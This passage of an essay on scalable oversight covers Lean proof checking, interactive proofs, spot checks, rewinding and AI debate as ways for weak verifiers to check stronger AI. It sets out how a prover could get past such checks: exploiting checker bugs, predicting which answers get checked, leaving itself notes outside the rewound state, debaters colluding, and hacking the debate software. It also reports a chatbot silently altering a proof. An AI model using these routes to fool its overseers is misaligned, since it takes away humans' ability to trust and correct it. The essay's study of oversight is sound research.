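Christiano also distinguishes "easier than doing" from "easy". He agrees that checking arbitrary software for security holes is much harder than writing secure software. But you can delegate work without being able to check every possible piece of it, and you don't always need certainty. Investigators miss a lot of fraud, but a reasonable chance of being caught still deters people. Wentworth answered that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if the penalty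 for missing a mistake were death. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if the penalty for making a mistake were the same.

They disagree most sharply about hidden flaws. An attacker can put all their effort into one spot, while a defender has to search everywhere. Christiano expects that even a much weaker judge can confirm a flaw once someone points it out. He mentions a programming contest in which entrants write code that looks innocent but does something underhand, and says that laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explains them. If the explanation fails to convince, the person who found the flaw can demonstrate it by breaking into the system.

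Wentworth was not persuaded by the lack of examples. If some flaws were too subtle for us to recognise even after an explanation, he would not expect us to notice many of them. Another commenter objected that an AI that points out one fault after another never establishes that none are left, which is what the person relying on the work needs to know.

The halting example isn't an obstacle if the official can refuse designs. He only has to approve some safe designs and almost no dangerous ones, not classify every possible design, so he can ask Ines for one she can show is safe. He gives up some completeness to keep soundness, which means turning away applicants whose safe designs nobody can explain simply. A state that refused everything its officials couldn't check would in effect cap its citizens' ability.

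The official can send back a design that puzzles him, but he will approve one that looks clear and has a fault he never thought of. Wentworth's refrigerator is therefore a more serious problem than his halting program. Checking a design can also be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the official. He needs a form of proof that he can check himself, and Ines has to be able to put her claim into that form.

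### How a kernel checks a proof

Mathematicians have gone furthest in finding such a form. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales gives the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, as an example of how laborious this used to be. It took about 20 person-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

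Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers built it around a small trusted component, the kernel, which must check every proof before anyone accepts it.

In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose the library has a proof that if a whole number is even, its square is even, and a user applies it to 6. The user must then supply a proof that 6 is even. If they do, the kernel accepts the combination as a proof that 36 is even. It rejects the step if they supply no proof or the wrong one, such as a proof that 8 is even. Every Lean proof breaks down into steps about as simple as this, and the kernel can check each one without any information about the proof's overall strategy.

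The rest of the software can be as clever or as unreliable as its makers like, because nothing it produces counts until the kernel accepts it. In some other proof assistants, the programming language enforces this separation. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) describes Robin Milner's design from half a century ago, in which other parts of the program can create theorems only by calling the kernel's rules of inference.

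### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence for weak checkers comes from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The Riemann zeta function maps complex numbers to complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these points are easy to find: −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of ½.

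On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that no human-readable paper came with it and written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

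A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had by then compiled the code without errors. Volunteers ran several proof checkers on it, including some that outsiders had written independently in different programming languages. The checkers used an exported copy containing only the raw proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

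*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker, con-leche, went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports a separate set of checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all the files, ran them through Lean's kernel again, and used a second kernel to check everything the main theorems depend on. He also listed the axioms behind those theorems, to check that the proof hadn't assumed something it should have proved, and found only Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran that version through six kernels,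 and all accepted it.

Mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true before they can explain why. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI. The guide's second draft takes the main inequality from the Lean version without proving it, and reduces it to thirteen hypotheses that still need writing up.

Yudkowsky claimed that people can't make a superior mind's most powerful plans safe by checking them first. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute that claim, because it isn't a plan for acting in the world. But it does refute the second premise as a general rule, since the kernel can distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one even though it could not have found any part of the argument.

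A capable prover may exploit a bug in the checker instead of producing a valid proof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that in July 2026 a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and an out-of-date version of a second checker. The developers quickly fixed the fault. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says he hasn't seen an AI exploit such a bug without being asked to. Machine Logic doubts that extra checkers add much, having found no case in which one caught an error the main kernel had missed. But de Moura writes that when an AI later found further faults in Lean's kernel, the second checker caught all of them.

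Lean's developers also set out to prove that a checker was sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so Breitner had con-leche translated into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method. A strong, untrusted AI thus improved the tools for judging AIs like itself, and people could verify the improvement without trusting the AI.

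### What people still had to judge

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement matches what people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, makes this the first thing to ask about any AI-written proof. His example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this error, because nobody could prove the result. An error that made a theorem too weak would be more dangerous, since a prover could succeed and everyone might think the intended theorem had been proved.

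For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk was small. Mathlib's version is a couple of lines long and says, in effect, that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the known exceptions, then the real part of *s* is ½. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before anyone had a proof, and experts had vetted the one in Mathlib. The volunteers then used two independent tools to confirm that the Mathlib statement was the one Alpöge had proved.

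Other statements are much harder to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Buzzard says that about 5,600 lines of definitions bear on what the theorem means, and that he has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. He also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies.

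A formal proof can also differ from the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. This showed that the theorem was true, but it didn't support the argument they had supplied. They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. If Ines sends the office a formal proof and a readable summary, the official can rely on the proof but still won't know whether the summary describes it.

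Even an accurate formal statement may fail to capture what people wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can ever "blow up" and allow infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that they can. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof applies a contrived external force to the fluid. The official wording permits such a force, but most specialists had been thinking of a fluid with none. Three mathematicians have since proved that the same method can't be extended to that case. Charles Fefferman, a leading expert, wrote the official wording in 2000, so the loophole didn't come from haste or ignorance.

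### Demanding proofs from powerful AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to apply the same discipline to powerful AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose running advanced AI only on hardware and software that carry proofs of meeting stated safety requirements. An untrusted AI could find the proofs, since a simple checker would confirm them. People would not need to understand how the AI thinks or match its intelligence.

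*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three parts that such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of a given disaster.

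Specifying what to prove may be harder than checking the proof. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which has an exact definition that mathematicians agree on, but nobody has an agreed formal definition of harm. It is unclear, for example, whether harm includes persuading someone to make a decision they later regret, or driving a competitor out of business. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He could not verify it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. He says that even for ordinary software, writing down exactly what you want in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program.

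A specification can be useful without defining harm in general, though. It could rule out particular dangers and leave the rest to other safeguards. Ines is well placed to offer such proofs because she runs as software, and a program is already a formal object. She might prove that her new memory never alters the files that hold her old memories, or that her program will stop within a second of an order from the office. The official could check both proofs with a kernel, however far ahead of him she was, but he would still depend on the world model. For instance, a proof that her program can't read a neighbour's memory assumes that the hardware keeps the two apart as its designers intended.

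She would find it much harder to prove that she will still care about her friends, or that her old memories will mean the same to her. For those claims, the official would have to judge whether any formal statement captured what he was worried about. The office could at least do this work before anyone applied, by publishing its specifications and inviting citizens to look for loopholes. It could then use the same text for every application. The Riemann hypothesis shows how well this can work. But the wording of the Navier–Stokes problem was public for 26 years before an AI won on a version that few specialists cared about, and a citizen who wanted to mislead the office would have a strong reason to look for a similar loophole.

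## Interactive proofs: questioning a stronger mind

Once Ines hands over a proof that a kernel can check, the official needs nothing more from her. But some true claims, such as a conference organiser's claim that no timetable can meet all her requirements, may have no proof short enough for anyone to read.

In the mid-1980s the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed a kind of proof in which the verifier questions the prover. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) describe two ways this extends the traditional idea. The verifier and prover exchange messages, and the verifier may make random choices and tolerate a small chance of error. By the usual definition, a prover with a true claim must succeed at least two thirds of the time, and no prover may succeed with a false claim more than a third of the time. The exact figures don't matter, because the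 verifier can bring both errors as close to zero as she likes by repeating the exchange and going by the majority result.

The random choices are essential. If Ines could predict every question, she could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the official would just be reading an ordinary proof.

### How random questions catch a liar

The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. Take the formula

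g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz

and suppose each of x, y and z can be 0 or 1. That gives eight combinations. Ines claims that if you work out g for each of them and add up the results, the total is 12.

The official could easily add eight numbers himself. With 100 variables, though, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, so he needs a method that doesn't require adding a number for each one.

He starts by asking Ines to add up the results over y and z only, leaving x unspecified. She sends 8x³ + 2x + 1. This equals 1 when x is 0 and 11 when x is 1, and those add up to 12, as they should. He still doesn't know whether she has sent the right formula, so he picks a number at random, 2, and finds that her formula gives 69 there. If she is honest, g(2, y, z) must add up to 69 over the four combinations of y and z, so he now has a sum of four numbers to check instead of eight.

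He does the same for y, choosing 3 at random, and then for z, choosing 6. The remaining claim is that g(2, 3, 6) is 46, which he can check by putting the three numbers into the original formula. The table shows this conversation next to one in which Ines falsely claims that the total is 13.

| Step | True claim: 12 | False claim: 13 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 8x³ + 3x + 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
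| Its value at x = 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Second message | 34 + y | 35 + y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 35 + 36 = 71 |
| Its value at y = 3 | 37 | 38 |
| Third message | 16 + 5z | 16 + 6z |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 22 = 38 |
| Its value at z = 6 | 46 | 52 |
| The official's own value for g(2, 3, 6) | 46: accept | 46: reject |

In the second conversation, every message agrees with the one before, so the official can detect the lie only at the last step. Ines had to send a false first message because the true one adds up to 12. From then on she was defending a false claim, and each step brought the official closer to a number he could work out for himself.

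She can escape detection only if one of his random numbers is a point where her false formula and the true one have the same value. Two different formulas whose highest power is x³ can agree at three points at most, and the official rejects any message with a higher power than g allows. Ines can choose those points, but she has to do so before she hears his number. If she knew he would say 2, she could send 8x³ − x² + 4x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, but at 2 it gives the true value, 69. She could then answer honestly for the rest of the conversation, and he would accept her false total.

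As with Freivalds' check, more intelligence wouldn't help her. She would have to predict a random number.

In practice, both parties do their arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. This gives the official a fixed set of numbers to choose from, called a field, F. If the formula has *m* variables and no variable has a power higher than *d*, the chance that he accepts a false total is at most *md*/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. Here *m* and *d* are both 3. With a prime of about a billion, Ines would get away with a false total less than once in 100 million attempts. With 100 variables and the same highest power, her chance would still be below one in three million, and the official would go through 100 short rounds instead of adding up 10³⁰ numbers.

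### From sums to IP = PSPACE

Computer scientists can use sums to prove claims about logic by turning logical statements into arithmetic. They write 1 for true and 0 for false. "a and b" becomes *ab*, "not a" becomes 1 − *a*, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). An organiser can therefore turn her requirements into a formula that equals 1 for every timetable that meets them all and 0 for every other. Adding up the formula over all possible timetables gives the number that work. Her claim that none exists is now the claim that this total is zero, which a strong enough prover could establish by sum-check.

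Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove that IP, the class of questions that have interactive proofs, is the same as PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It contains all of NP, as well as questions about who can force a win in many board games, provided that the number of moves is limited in the same way. A weak player could therefore question a perfect one and become almost certain that a position is won, without learning how to win it.

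These early protocols required a lot of work from the prover. According to MIT's notes, proving an answer by Shamir's method can take exponentially longer than finding it. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum later found a "doubly efficient" protocol for calculations that can be arranged in a small number of layers, each with many steps running in parallel. The prover does a manageable amount of extra work. The verifier's work depends on the length of the question and the number of layers, and hardly at all on the total number of steps.

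Interactive proofs are further evidence against the premise that recognising a fault takes as much ability as producing the work. The official's assurance doesn't depend on how clever Ines is, even for claims with no known short written proof. But the theorem covers only questions stated in exact mathematical terms, and much of what a licensing office wants to know depends on human judgment.

### Tasks that consult people

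In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract. The contract's quality depends on the quality of each passage, which only a lawyer can judge. Having a lawyer read everything would be too expensive, so the verifier wants to be sure of the contract's quality after consulting the lawyer on only a few passages.

Computer scientists treat the lawyer as an oracle, meaning a source of answers whose inner workings the procedure can't inspect. A database can be an oracle too. A proof method "relativizes" if it still works when the task involves consulting any oracle. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

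IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and the last step of sum-check suggests why. The official had to work out g(2, 3, 6), although the original sum involved only zeros and ones, and he could do it because he had the formula. Suppose that part of g is a lawyer's verdict on a clause, with each clause coded as a string of zeros and ones. The lawyer can judge any real clause, but no clause has the code (2, 3, 6), so the official can't get the value he needs by asking the lawyer.

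A different protocol might have avoided this problem, but for some tasks no quick check exists. Suppose the office would approve Ines's design only if human reviewers found all 1,000 of its components acceptable, and they would object to one. Ines changes that verdict to a "yes", reports the others accurately, and applies the office's rule correctly. Her reasoning is valid, but if the official asks the reviewers again about 100 randomly chosen components, he will miss the false answer 90% of the time.

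*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no general method avoids this. In the random oracle model (the "ROM" of the title), where an oracle gives random answers, no protocol can verify every computation that consults the oracle while keeping the verifier's work small. The result holds even if the verifier can question the prover and the prover is assumed to have only limited computing power.

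### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues recover a guarantee by restricting the tasks. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. To report a false result from such a computation, Ines has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, which makes random checks practical.

Suppose a review puts 100,000 questions to human reviewers, and a false result would need at least 5% of the answers to be false. If the result is false, each random check has at most a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that 59 checks all find nothing is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If one false answer in 200 could produce a false result, the official would need about 600 checks for the same assurance. In general, he needs roughly 3/ε checks, where ε is the smallest fraction of false answers that could produce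 a false result. This doesn't depend on the total number of questions, so 59 checks would also be enough for a review with 100 million questions if a false result still required at least 5% of the answers to be false.

The official also has to make sure that Ines doesn't change her answers once she knows which ones he will check. In one of the protocols that Chen and colleagues describe, the prover carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this record, and she can't in practice find another record with the same fingerprint. She then uses an established cryptographic method to prove that the answers in the record lead to the result she claims. The verifier waits until after this proof to choose 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and he puts the same questions to the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of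 the answers are false, the chance that he catches none of them is at most about 14%. He can repeat the procedure to lower it.

A prover with enough computing power could defeat the fingerprint by finding a second record that matches it. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers of unlimited power, but these require considerably more work from the verifier.

They think it's natural to require robustness of human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depended on one or two answers wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority view of several people.

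That won't always work. Suppose the office asks five reviewers about each of Ines's 1,000 components and goes by the majority on each. One reviewer's slip no longer matters. But Ines can now hide a bad component by falsifying three answers out of 5,000, a smaller fraction than one in 1,000. The official would need about 5,000 random checks to be 95% sure of catching her, so he might as well ask every question again. Repeating questions protects a checklist against honest mistakes but doesn't give it the robustness that spot checks require. Safety reviews are often checklists of this kind, because one fatal flaw is usually enough to condemn a design.

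Other kinds of structure can replace robustness. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of moderate degree, the verifier needs to consult it only once, at a random point, for the same reason that sum-check works. Human judgment probably can't be put into this form, although a database can.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, propose that the oracle digitally sign each answer. Ines could then not alter a reviewer's verdict without forging a signature. The office could verify a result that depended on a single answer without going back to the reviewers, and anyone else could check the same certificate. (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers the related problem of checking such computations without learning anything else about them.) But signatures seem better suited to databases than to people.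 The reviewers would have to answer all 1,000 questions, whereas a prover who could predict their answers would need to consult them only for the spot checks. A signature also proves only who gave an answer, and the answer may still be wrong.

For robust computations without signatures, Goldwasser and Kalai have the verifier keep a secret key that hides which answers it will check. They prove that some secrecy of this kind is generally necessary. If the checking procedure is fixed and public, has only short public settings and consults the oracle about only a few of the answers, a prover can fool it even when the task is just to report a majority vote. Their method also lets the prover update a short proof after every step, so an overseer could follow a long task while it runs. This requires every intermediate state to be robust, which a robust final result doesn't guarantee.

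### Rewinding the prover

Overseers can save software and restore it later, which no examiner can do with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs in which the verifier may rewind the prover to an earlier state, so that it has no memory of what followed.

A map-colouring problem shows why this helps. Ines claims to have coloured a map of 50 countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but this map can't be coloured that way. If the official asks her for the colours of any two neighbouring countries, she can say "red" for the first and "blue" for the second. He could question her all day without catching her, as long as she remembers what she has already told him.

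Now suppose he saves her state before asking anything. He asks for the colour of one country, restores the saved state, and asks about its neighbour. She can't adjust her second answer to fit the first, because she has no memory of the first question. Police get a similar advantage by questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Her answer for each country from the saved state is already fixed, as if she had coloured the whole map in advance. No valid colouring of the map exists, so at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. If the map has 120 borders and he picks one at random, he has at least a one in 120 chance of exposing her each time.

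Guan and colleagues' protocol gives much better odds. The prover computes an encoded version of its record and keeps it instead of sending it. The verifier reads small pieces of the encoding, rewinding the prover before each one. Because any two valid encodings differ in many places, a false claim leaves traces throughout, and a few pieces are enough to reveal it. For robust computations, the method is sound against provers of unlimited power and needs no cryptographic fingerprint.

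Avoiding cryptography matters if the prover may be far more capable than the people who designed it. Guan and colleagues point to AI-discovered results from 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. A proposed faster attack on a widely used type of encryption depends on the same results. With rewinding, the verifier no longer has to assume that some problem is too hard for the prover to solve, but does have to make an assumption about who controls the prover's computer.

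They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small program that guessed a digit from only six of the image's pixels and was right about 59% of the time. The computation showed it many sets of six pixels from the same image and reported whether most of its guesses were, say, a 5. The verifier consulted the oracle about 76 times, and this number hardly changed as the computation grew from 256 sets to about 67 million (2²⁶). The chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

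The verifier needed few queries mostly because these computations were robust. A liar would typically have had to change about 30% of the answers to change the result, and Guan and colleagues had selected images for which the smallest version was fairly robust. They also acknowledge that a majority vote doesn't require a prover, since the verifier could estimate the result by sampling about 76 guesses. The protocol would be needed for tasks that process the answers further, or in which earlier answers determine later questions, but they haven't yet tried it on those. On the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as simply carrying out the task, and the verifier took about an eighth as long. For anything below several million sets, the verifier would have been faster doing the task than checking it.

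The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind. If Ines could leave herself a note on another server, she could read it after each restoration and keep her answers consistent. Even a clock might help her by showing that time had passed since the saved state. An official using this method would have to control everything Ines could read or write while he questioned her. It is a separate question whether he would be entitled to do that to a person, or to rewind her at all.

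### Verifiers who make mistakes

In the protocols for oracles, human judgments define the right answer and a computer verifies. Zhang and colleagues consider a human verifier, who may carry out a check incorrectly.

Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and let *c* be the chance that the person does carry it out properly. In the worst case, every bungled check passes. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

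1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop. The reviewer starts with a score of 1, divides it by this bound each time a check passes, and rejects the claim if any check fails. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the reviewer accepts only once the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. They prove that this limit holds over the whole review, even if the prover adapts its answers as it goes.

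They apply the rule to Freivalds' check on matrix products, which half of all false products pass each time. If the reviewer carries out the check properly at least 98.9% of the time, each pass nearly doubles the score, and five passes take it above 20. A false product has at most about a 3.3% chance of passing all five checks. If the prover also responds adequately 99% of the time, a true product passes all five about 90% of the time.

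The alternative is to multiply the matrices by hand and compare the results. Done properly, this would catch every error. But it is longer and more tiring, and in the example the reviewer gets it right only 93.8% of the time. The chance of accepting a false product could then be as high as 6.2%, which is over the limit. Five easy checks are therefore safer here, even though each one misses half of all errors.

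No people took part, so the reliability figures come from an assumed model of effort and mental load. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the researchers told the other model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its answers. Splitting a task into small pieces doesn't always make each piece easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

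People also like to follow up on whatever seems suspicious, which is sensible but lets a clever prover steer them. Zhang and colleagues let a reviewer pursue suspicions as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead. Suppose an organiser has 100 requirements for a timetable, and each round has a 50% chance of being a check of one requirement drawn at random. A timetable with a conflict then has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failing in any round, even if her other questions are useless.

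The most doubtful assumption concerns *c*. The guarantee requires the reviewer to carry out checks properly at some minimum rate, even when the prover's answers are designed to confuse. Comparing two entries in a timetable probably meets this condition, but judging whether a paragraph about memory design supports its conclusion may not, because Ines could write the paragraph so that most people misread it. Sum-check protects the official against a prover of any ability because he can be relied on to do the arithmetic. When the checks depend on his understanding what Ines writes, his protection also depends on her ability.

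### Tasks that nobody can describe

All the protocols for oracles assume that the verifier knows what computation the prover should carry out. Chen and colleagues name this as a limit of their work. Their verifier is too weak to do the computation but has a description of it, and they leave open whether any protocol could work without such a description. They point out that people may want to train an AI to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

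The official can specify a review that he could never carry out. For example, 10,000 people might examine every part of Ines's design, question one another for a century and vote by a fixed rule. If Ines could predict their answers, and the result were robust, she could prove to him in an afternoon what they would conclude. He would still have to decide, without help from her proof, whether that review was a good way to find out if the design was safe.

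He can describe how to test whether the new memory returns every file that the old one stored, but he may have no idea how anyone, even with unlimited time, would determine whether the enhanced Ines will still care about her friends. Unless he can describe a procedure for that, he has no computation whose result she could prove to him.

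## Debate: letting strong minds check each other

Ines, or somebody else with her abilities, may know a good way to test her design that the official would never think of. Suppose the official asks Teo, another enhanced citizen, to argue against her application. If one of her 1,000 components is unacceptable, 100 random checks will probably miss it. But if Teo knows which one it is, he can name it, and the official has to ask the reviewers about only that component.

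*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. Each system can attack any part of what the other has said, so the dispute should narrow to a claim the judge can check.

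### Narrowing a dispute to one step

One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. Suppose Ines claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She splits the range in half and says how many primes each half contains. Her two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one is false. Teo picks a half with a false figure, Ines splits that half the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.

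| Range in dispute | Ines's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512–1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768–1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896–1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 960–1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 992–1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 992–1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000–1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000–1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

Ines is now claiming that 1,001 is prime, but it is 7 × 143, so Teo wins. The official has checked ten additions and looked at one number. If Ines had given the right total, she could have given true figures throughout, and Teo would have had no false one to pick. A debate about all the primes of up to 300 digits would take about 1,000 steps, although nobody could go through those numbers one by one. The same method can find a mistake in a long calculation. Ines says what the result was halfway through, Teo says which half went wrong, and they keep halving the disputed part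 until they disagree about a single step.

Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the large class of questions that interactive proofs can also settle. Any such question can be turned into a debate in which Ines and Teo take turns making statements, as in a game. The answer depends on whether Ines can choose her statements so that, whatever Teo replies, the judge eventually has to agree with her.

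The proof for debate still works when the task involves consulting people, unlike the proof that IP = PSPACE. A debate about a contract ends with one of its clauses, which the official can show to a lawyer, whereas sum-check could end with a question about a clause that doesn't exist.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. Two other programs saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when the program arguing for the wrong digit had to announce it at the start, and to 74.4% when that program could change its digit later. The debaters knew more than the judge, which is easier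 to arrange than making them more intelligent.

### What debate assumes

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In informal trials, Irving and colleagues had people debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Suppose the honest debater points to a cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that grass would continue above or below that spot. The liar must then invent another explanation, which also has to fit the rest of the picture. Each debater could show the judge one pixel, which was usually enough for the honest one to win. Irving and colleagues stress that only experiments can settle whether lying is also harder in more complicated debates.

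Debaters don't have to be honest by nature. Both can choose what to argue for, and they may give the same answer, so if the truth is easier to defend, both have a reason to defend it. For AI systems, this works only if training continues until neither side could do much better by changing its tactics. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists this among the claims a developer would have to defend. The developer would also have to show that the trained system rarely makes mistakes, that its error rate stays low in use, and that nothing unacceptable can happen at that error rate. The last claim would be hard to show if a single wrong approval could be disastrous.

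The debaters also have to be about equally able, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute. AI developers can arrange this by using the same model on both sides, but they have to keep the two sides opposed. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the debaters could agree on a false story and both collect the reward. A very capable system might also break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win.

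With digital persons, it is hard to find debaters who are both equally matched and opposed. A copy of Ines would have her ability and her knowledge of the design, but would presumably want the application to succeed. Teo has less reason to want that, but he also knows less about the design. And although only one of them can win the debate, Ines could promise to go easy on Teo's application next year if he goes easy on hers. The office could pay him for every flaw it confirms, but the payment would have to be worth more to him than anything she could offer.

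Finally, the judge has to be good enough. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear. In their example, two advisers argue about where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The traveller might feel sure after each statement and change their mind after the next. A debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing to add, even if the judge already feels sure.

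The judge must also accept that a debater who loses one point loses the debate, however good their other points were. People may find this rule unnatural, but without it the debaters would have to go through every point.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Teo always knew which half had the false figure, so he had to be able to count the primes himself. The original theory allows this because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and finding the flaw in an argument may take far more work than writing the argument.

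*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater defending the truth needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the other debater has unlimited computation. Roughly, Ines does the whole review and writes down every step. Teo reads the record and points to the first step he thinks is wrong, and the official checks that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the official needs the same number of human judgments however long the review is.

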